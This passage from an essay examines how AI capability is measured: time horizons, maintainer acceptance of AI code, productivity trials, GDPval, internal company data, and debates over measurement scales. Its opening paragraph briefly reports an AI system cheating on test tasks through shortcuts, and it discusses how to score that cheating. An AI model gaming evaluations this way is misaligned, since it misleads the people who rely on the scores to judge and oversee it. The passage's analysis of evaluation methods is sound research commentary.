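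A tester could instead block the shortcut and rerun the tasks, so that the result would not depend on a decision about how to score cheating. This takes more work and is possible only for shortcuts that reviewers have noticed. Until someone does this, a fair report of the system's time horizon would give a range of 10 to 36 hours and note how often the system cheated.

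## From test tasks to real work

Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would describe only tasks prepared for testing. Suppose an AI system has to fix a bug in a test. The instructions describe the fault, the system gets every file it needs, and an automatic check decides whether the repair works. In a company, the same bug might reach a programmer as a customer's complaint that "the export is broken". The programmer has to work out which export the customer means, ask whether another team relies on the current behaviour, and write a repair that colleagues can maintain, and no program checks whether all of this was done well.

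Test tasks are usually self-contained, clearly specified and scored automatically, and they need little background knowledge. Much real work has none of these features, and turning it into a test doesn't fully remove the difference. OpenAI points out that open-source bug reports don't always make clean tasks for a model, because people wrote them for other people, who could discuss them at length. Similarly, some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject working repairs because they were written to check one particular change.

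### Passing the tests and finishing the job

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic scoring with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the work as a whole is good enough to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. These tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. Claude's code passed the human-written tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its code changes, and none was ready to use.

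Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. Three of the four did what the task asked, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent.

That study was small, and METR's staff were not maintainers, the people who decide what goes into those projects. METR (2026) therefore recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 code changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with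 a rate of 34% got an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' automatic scores were 24 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, or 35 points without the adjustment. Some of the rejected changes only broke the project's style rules, but others damaged unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

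The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompts might fix many of the problems. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier. It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but among models that led the field on release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error.

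### Does AI make programmers faster?

Flawed code can still save time if fixing it is quicker than writing it from scratch. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this at METR with a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, most developers used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet built in.

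Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. People's impressions of how much AI speeds them up are evidently weak evidence of its actual effect.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour did not guarantee that it would help these developers. METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take people new to a project, and these developers knew their code well. A system can complete half of the hour-long test tasks and still slow down an expert who has to explain the job, check the result and repair it.

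METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). In a later summary, METR wrote that the data suggest newer models "cause material acceleration", though both intervals include zero change.

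The real savings were probably larger than these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. That cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. Timing single tasks also works badly when a developer runs several agents at once, because each task may take longer even though the developer finishes more in a day. METR concluded that it had to redesign the study.

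### Tests built from paid work

Trials like these are slow, and they cover only programming. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. These professionals, who had 14 years of experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks, each with a request, any reference files and a finished piece of work. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete each task.

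For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human's work with an AI model's, without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. These judgements are less consistent than an automatic score, since two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Prompting also affected the results. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work carefully, together with a few other set-up changes, raised the share of runs in which it looked at its own documents as images from 15% to 97%. The prompting improved its win rate by five percentage points.

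A similar-sounding test from the same month, October 2025, gave a very different result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 whole projects, mostly from freelancers who had already sold the work to clients. The projects included animations, floor plans, games and data analysis. Three evaluators judged whether each AI deliverable was at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991.

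| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Standard of success | As good as the human's work, or better | At least as good, and acceptable to a client |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The kind of work probably explains more of this gap than the greater length of the freelance projects. The standards of success are too similar to explain most of it, and the projects weren't badly specified, because the agents got a full brief and all the input files. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as concentrating on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration, where models were already strong. Their own collection contains much more design, audio and video. Agents often couldn't check such work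 by looking at or listening to it, and some made basic mistakes, such as delivering eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. About 18% of deliverables included corrupted files and 36% were incomplete.

A single agent could produce both scores. If it succeeded at half of all office documents and 1% of design projects, it would score about 45% on a test that is nine-tenths documents and one-tenth design, and about 6% on a test with those proportions reversed. Any figure for "the share of work that AI can do" therefore depends on how much someone decides each kind of work should count.

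GDPval also excludes tasks that require conversations or much unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and dealing with clients, so success on every task would not show that a system could do any of these jobs. But the index also excludes back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily check it in a web browser. AI agents are relatively good at software, so the 2.5% may have understated the share of all remote work they could do, even in 2025. Both scores are about a year older than the leading models of late 2026.

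### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

An AI company can study what its staff ask AI agents to do instead of inventing tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for the company's researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

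The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Knowing only that a job would take three hours was not enough to predict very well whether an agent would finish it.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone. Researchers may have learned which jobs agents do well, which would raise the success rate, or they may have started delegating harder jobs, which would lower it. There is some evidence that users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are delegating more ambitious work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users who had delegated at least one task of more than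 eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

Researchers value the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. In interviews, though, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement. An agent that fails more than half the time can be very useful if its failures are easy to spot and someone can run several agents at once.

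### Are extrapolated time horizons far too long?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the best-known forecasts. Naam converts Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR-style time horizons and compares them with the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside each company. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the AI frontier as a whole on 1 September, Naam extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. This implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. Naam says the gap is growing.

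A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates gives a similar result. It assumes that every task in a band is as long as the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours), then draws the type of curve METR uses through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
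| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam's argument would suggest, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's newest tasks. The two horizons differ so much because the October curve is shallow, and the 80% figure depends on extending it far below the shortest tasks in the table. Naam's choice of 80% therefore makes the gap look larger and progress look slower than the usual 50% would. At 50%, a horizon of a working week is about 18 times as long as OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

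An 18-fold gap is still large, but the two numbers don't measure the same thing. METR checks that its tasks are possible and that the instructions are complete, whereas a researcher may delegate an idea that cannot work, or a job that requires a decision only the researcher can make. If a fifth of the delegated tasks in each band were like this, no agent could succeed on more than 80% of the tasks in a band. Leaving those tasks out would increase the implied 50% horizon for October from 2.2 hours to 4.1, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. Critics raised the problem of impossible tasks with Naam, along with the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead of OpenAI's.

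The time estimates may differ too. If OpenAI estimates how long a task would take one of its own researchers, who knows the code, rather than a newcomer, its three-hour tasks might count as much longer ones at METR. The standards of success also differ. An agent that needs one correction from a researcher has not finished unaided, even if it did nearly all the work. In METR's tests, though, an agent can pass with code that no maintainer would accept. Selection affects only the company data, because METR's agents have to attempt every task.

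Other internal figures look much better for AI. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that in May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Without knowing how long those tasks were or what counted as success, we can't tell whether Claude was more capable than OpenAI's agents or had an easier test.

Naam is right that a time horizon of 20 or 40 hours doesn't mean a researcher can hand over a week's work and expect to get it back finished, and OpenAI's data are good evidence for his point. They are much weaker evidence that METR overstates what the models can do on METR's own kind of task. The ratio of 133 reflects a real gap but also differences in reliability, timing, task choice and developer. A fair test would give the same agents a random sample of real research tasks, time both insiders and newcomers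 on them, and have the researchers judge the results.

### Measuring the effect instead of the ability

All of these studies except the productivity trial measure what AI systems can finish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries instead to estimate how much difference the systems make to AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

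On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

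Faster progress could have causes other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the explanation. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Taken literally, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. But there was no comparison group of researchers working without AI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate.

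This measures effect, which can differ from capability in both directions. If coding takes up half of a project and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. But agents that fail at most long tasks could still double the speed of research if people use them well, so a doubling doesn't show that AI can do a researcher's job.

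Measures of activity are an even poorer guide to AI's effect on productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

METR's estimate also depends on the benchmarks behind the index, which mostly test clearly specified tasks, so the gains may not carry over to messier work. The figure of 1.9 relies on equal steps on the index being equal amounts of progress, which may not be true.

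The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above two.

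## Where the notions disagree

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9-fold depends on the measure of capability that METR used. Another reasonable measure could give a different figure, and for some systems the measures disagree completely. Consider six awkward cases:

- an exhaustive search program, which tries every possible answer until a checker accepts one
- a chess engine that beats every human player and can do nothing else
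- a lookup table that contains the answers to every published benchmark
- natural selection, which produced eyes and wings
- a model that proves a hard theorem once in 10,000 attempts
- a dependable assistant that finishes ordinary jobs but discovers nothing

The verdicts on the theorem prover concern only its theorem.

| | Optimisation power | Universal intelligence | Learning efficiency | Benchmark score | Capability index | Time horizon |
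|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Maximum, given time | Low | About zero | Near zero with one attempt | Very low | Very short |
| Chess engine | High in chess | Almost zero | Low | 100% in chess, zero elsewhere | Low or none | None |
| Lookup table | High | Almost zero | Zero | 100% on public tests | High, if the tests are public | Very short |
| Natural selection | Vast, if anyone could calculate it | Undefined | Low | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
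| Theorem prover | High when it succeeds | Tiny | Tiny | 0.01% with one attempt, 63% with 10,000 | No change | No change |
| Dependable assistant | Low per job | Fairly high | Unknown | High on ordinary tests | Fairly high | Up to the length of its jobs |

Most of these disagreements come from choices that a measure leaves to its user. For exhaustive search, the user chooses how long the program runs. At a billion tries a second, the program hits a 30-bit target in about a second, but a 60-bit target could take 37 years and an 80-bit target 38 million years. The program gets full credit under optimisation power if it runs long enough. Universal intelligence doesn't limit computing time either, and its top scorer, AIXI, is itself a kind of exhaustive search. But AIXI searches through possible explanations before it acts, whereas a program that tries one action after another loses rewards while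 it searches.

The number of attempts matters just as much for the theorem prover. In METR's usual six runs, the prover would almost certainly fail every time, so the theorem would add nothing to the prover's time horizon. If a valid proof is a 100-bit target, subtracting about 13 bits for the 10,000 attempts leaves 87, which is far too many to attribute to luck.

The chess engine's results depend on which items it is tested on. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its field. Epoch also requires results on at least four benchmarks, so the engine would probably get no value. The engine's optimisation power depends on the baseline. If only one legal move in eight would have done as well at each of 40 moves, a win scores 120 bits against a baseline of random moves. If the baseline is a grandmaster who would have won one game in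 16 in the engine's place, the same win scores 4 bits.

The lookup table does well on public tests and badly on private ones. It would have a very short time horizon because only about 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public. If the baseline is random guessing, it scores 1,000 bits for answering 500 four-option questions correctly. But whoever compiled the table did the work, and the score is zero if the baseline assumes the answers are already known. The result is clearer under the conditional analysis of capability, where the table's correct answers don't count because it isn't attempting the problems.

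Natural selection can't be tested with a benchmark because nobody can give it questions. Calculating its optimisation power requires a baseline of what would have lived without selection and a ranking of organisms. Reproductive success is the obvious ranking, but which variant reproduces best can depend on its rivals. A similar process can be tested once a programmer supplies a scoring rule. AlphaEvolve, for example, uses such a rule to choose the best programs, which it then modifies.

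The assistant's rank depends largely on whether the evaluator adds its results together or scores each one separately. If each ordinary job is a 10-bit target, 1,000 unrelated jobs add up to 10,000 bits, a hundred times as many as the proof. An evaluator who scores each result separately would rank the prover first. METR's rule is closer to separate scoring, since a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

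### From one domain to general capability

A system that achieves a very rare result in one domain may seem likely to be capable in general. That conclusion needs four premises:

- The target was small, by a baseline and ranking that someone fixed in advance.
- The system found the target itself, and not by luck.
- Its method also works in other domains.
- The method is affordable there.

The assistant's ordinary jobs aren't small targets, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Natural selection has no agreed baseline or ranking and is extremely slow. The lookup table didn't find its answers, while the chess engine found its moves by a method that relies on the rules of chess. Exhaustive search works in any domain where answers can be checked, but every extra bit doubles the computation required.

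The theorem prover comes closest to satisfying all four. If it is a language model, it can at least attempt almost anything people do in text. But a success rate of one in 10,000 is useful only where a checker can pick out the success, and most domains don't have one.

Inferring general capability from an extraordinary result works better for the leading language models. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier and learned unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as people needed. Models that score higher on one test also tend to score higher on others. However, this evidence comes from testing models in many domains, so it would support a claim of general capability even if none of the models had done anything extraordinary. Someone who knew only that a system had proved a famous theorem could not tell whether it was a broad model or a specialised prover.

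### From test scores to results that no test contains

People also argue from high benchmark scores to achievements that no benchmark includes, such as a new theory in physics. This argument has different premises:

- The system earned its scores by solving the problems.
- The achievement requires the abilities that the benchmarks test.
- Those abilities are still enough when the problem is harder than any test item.
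- Someone, or some program, can recognise progress towards the result.

The first premise does not hold for the lookup table, and the second does not hold for the chess engine. An evaluator can partly check the second premise by using Zhou and colleagues' rubrics to rate both the benchmark's questions and the intended achievement, though a rater may not know what an undiscovered theory would require.

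The assistant fails the third premise. GPT-6 Astra also largely failed it, scoring 98% on research problems with known answers and 3% on unsolved ones. The fourth premise is doubtful for work that needs judgement. In METR's November tests, models did badly at designing evaluations, which no program can score. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

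Good evidence supports a weaker inference, from one set of tests to another. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating the index to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both values, and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond alone. So results on many benchmarks, most of which don't involve long tasks, are a good guide to which models can do long tasks.

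High scores also give some indication of which models will make discoveries first, since the models that solved famous problems in 2026 came from developers whose models also led the benchmarks. But the scores don't show how often a model will succeed, and a low score doesn't rule out a discovery. The theorem prover, for example, would score 0.01% with one attempt per problem.

### Straight lines and exponentials

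A ranking is enough to claim that one model is better than another, but claiming that progress is speeding up requires a scale with equal steps. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability provides such a scale.

For roughly the same models, the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen more or less in a straight line since 2024, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. Lewis argues that the charts of these two measures are essentially the same chart with a different vertical axis.

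According to Epoch AI, five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was new. At that ratio, the recent rate of 14 points a year would double the time horizon every 4.3 months. This matches the doubling time of 131 days that METR measured for models released since 2023.

If three models have index values of 140, 150 and 160, and the first has a horizon of 1 hour, this conversion gives the others horizons of 4 and 16 hours. The two steps are equal on the index, but the second is four times as large in hours. The results fit both descriptions, so we can't tell from them which step was the bigger improvement in capability.

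Lewis traces the index's equal steps to the logistic curve that Epoch uses to convert scores into capability. On that curve, going from 88% to 99.3% on a benchmark is as big an improvement as going from 27% to 88%. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first improvement is less than a fifth as big as the second. Ho and colleagues found that both fitted the scores about equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation.

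Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because changing the curve would leave the broad trend much the same. A more serious problem is that Epoch assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. There is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles and science questions should rise with capability in the same way. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the results would determine only the order of the models.

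People also design benchmarks to separate the models of their day. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. Many of them test reasoning, which newer models are good at. That might make steady progress look like an acceleration. METR's collection also combines very short tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply. The 2024 speed-ups in both measures may therefore share a cause in the tests, in which case neither confirms the other. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since real progress could produce the same pattern.

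On METR's tasks, each extra six percentage points in the share solved corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. Lewis suggests that this mostly reflects how long people take, which grows exponentially as tasks get harder. Steady improvement at harder tasks therefore appears as exponential growth in hours.

Treating the time horizon as a direct measure of capability also has odd consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's whole horizon. If capability were proportional to the horizon, one version update would have been a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that Opus 4.6 was above the trend and that its margin of error is large. But the same problem arises on any exponential trend, because growth over any period longer than the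 doubling time exceeds all the growth before it.

Even with a perfect scale for test results, we would still need to relate what the test measures to what someone cares about. In Lewis's football analogy, a stopwatch measures running speed accurately, and faster players tend to be better, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *General capability* said that AI's grammar and vocabulary had improved but its writing had not. Another thought that the largest models did write a little better.

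### Are hours or money a better unit?

Some readers thought Lewis was asking too much. One commenter on *General capability* pointed out that thermometers based on different physical effects can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between, and that even the standard temperature scale is partly a convention. That is true, but physicists had good reasons to choose that scale. For example, the pressure of a thin gas at constant volume is proportional to its temperature in kelvins. Nobody has found a comparable law for AI capability. Lewis thinks a theory that provides one might arrive eventually, as it did for temperature.

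Another reader suggested taking the logarithm of the horizon, which turns the exponential into a straight line. Lewis replied that this makes a better chart but doesn't show whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. A commenter discussing *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* preferred the index for measuring the pace of general progress because it draws on more varied data. That is a good reason to trust its ranking, but more data of the same kind can't establish that its steps are equal.

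Epoch AI says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. People's impressions are a rough test of this, and the original index did poorly. It put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many people were more impressed by the earlier jump. Ho and colleagues suggested that frequent releases had made the later jump less noticeable, or that the data on old models were too sparse. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps mostly reflect the statistical model's assumptions.

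Human time is the strongest candidate for a meaningful unit of AI capability. METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express AI capabilities in human terms. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* questions trends in most benchmark scores, but treats time horizons, productivity studies and agents' profits as more natural measures.

Nguyen and Fithian compare the horizon to the Lexile framework, which ties reading ability to the difficulty of texts. They list five questions to ask about any such outside yardstick. For human time, they assume good answers to three, such as whether the tasks represent real work, and examine whether it predicts which tasks are hard for AI systems and whether that relationship is the same along the whole scale. On METR's software tasks, human time does predict difficulty overall, but the relationship is not uniform,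 because it is flat between 2 and 30 minutes. They suggest that human time may not be the best yardstick in robotics.

Measuring tasks in hours answers part of Lewis's objection, because an hour is a real unit. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can do a four-hour job doesn't need a scale of general capability. But the length of a job depends on whom METR times, and an agent that can do jobs twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful.

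Lewis finds economic measures the least bad, because people care about money and jobs for their own sake. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) calculates a capability-adjusted price index for AI services, and its results don't depend on the capability scale's zero point or unit. This solves only part of Lewis's problem, because Lewis argues that the relative sizes of the steps on the scale are arbitrary too. Stretching the top of the scale, unlike changing its zero point or unit, would alter those relative sizes and could change the estimated value of an improvement.

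Revenue avoids the capability scale, but it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product. Extrapolating revenue is no safer. A commenter on Lewis's post noted that on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. Revenue is also a poor measure of dangerous abilities, since most of the harm from a cyberattack doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

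Lewis's argument succeeds against claims about the size of improvements in general capability, but the measures are still useful because many practical questions don't depend on equal steps.

### Matching the measure to the question

Measures of capability disagree least when they are used to rank models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that Artificial Analysis had rescaled its index at least five times without renaming it. The median model's new score was between 56% and 88% of its old one, depending on the revision. Yet a separate capability scale built from the same company's benchmark results put models in nearly the same order as each version of the index, with rank correlations from 0.91 to 0.99. An index is therefore good for comparing models that are far apart, but a test that resembles the intended work is better for comparing two close rivals.

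A forecaster doesn't need a true scale either, only a measure whose past trend is likely to continue. One commenter on *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* thought that if some simple distortion of the axis had made the trend straight so far, extending the line could still give good predictions. The choice of axis still affects the forecast. If the time horizon has grown from 5 hours to 10, then after another equal interval a straight line in hours predicts 15 hours, while a straight line in logarithms predicts 20. METR's past results fit the logarithmic line better.

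Predicting when the time horizon will reach a month does not establish what will happen then. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings at Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own development, less than a year away. That conclusion needs both a trend and an argument about which abilities self-improvement requires.

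Averages and 50% success rates can be badly misleading for setting a safety threshold. A model that carries out a dangerous task in 1% of attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts, if the attempts are independent. Yet gaining this ability might not change the model's index value or time horizon. Evaluators should test the dangerous task itself, with the tools and number of attempts an attacker could use. Measuring capability in bits can give earlier warning where researchers can estimate a tiny but rising chance of success from the model's probabilities.

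Thresholds based on the speed of progress are harder to defend, because they require each point on the scale to represent the same amount of improvement. If a point near the top of Anthropic's index represented half as much improvement as a point lower down, the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR measured would disappear.

Whether a system can practically make a rare discovery depends on the chance of success per attempt, the cost of an attempt, and whether anyone can recognise a success. At $5 an attempt, the theorem prover would cost $50,000 per proof on average, which is affordable for an important theorem if a computer can check the attempts. Without a checker, mathematicians would have to read about 10,000 attempts to find one proof.

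The chance of success is usually unknown before the first success, and estimating it from failures alone takes many attempts. Even the theorem prover would have a 37% chance of failing 10,000 times in a row. Success on a related, easier problem may be more informative. For example, OpenAI's agents solved the version of the Navier–Stokes problem without viscosity before they solved the Navier–Stokes problem itself.
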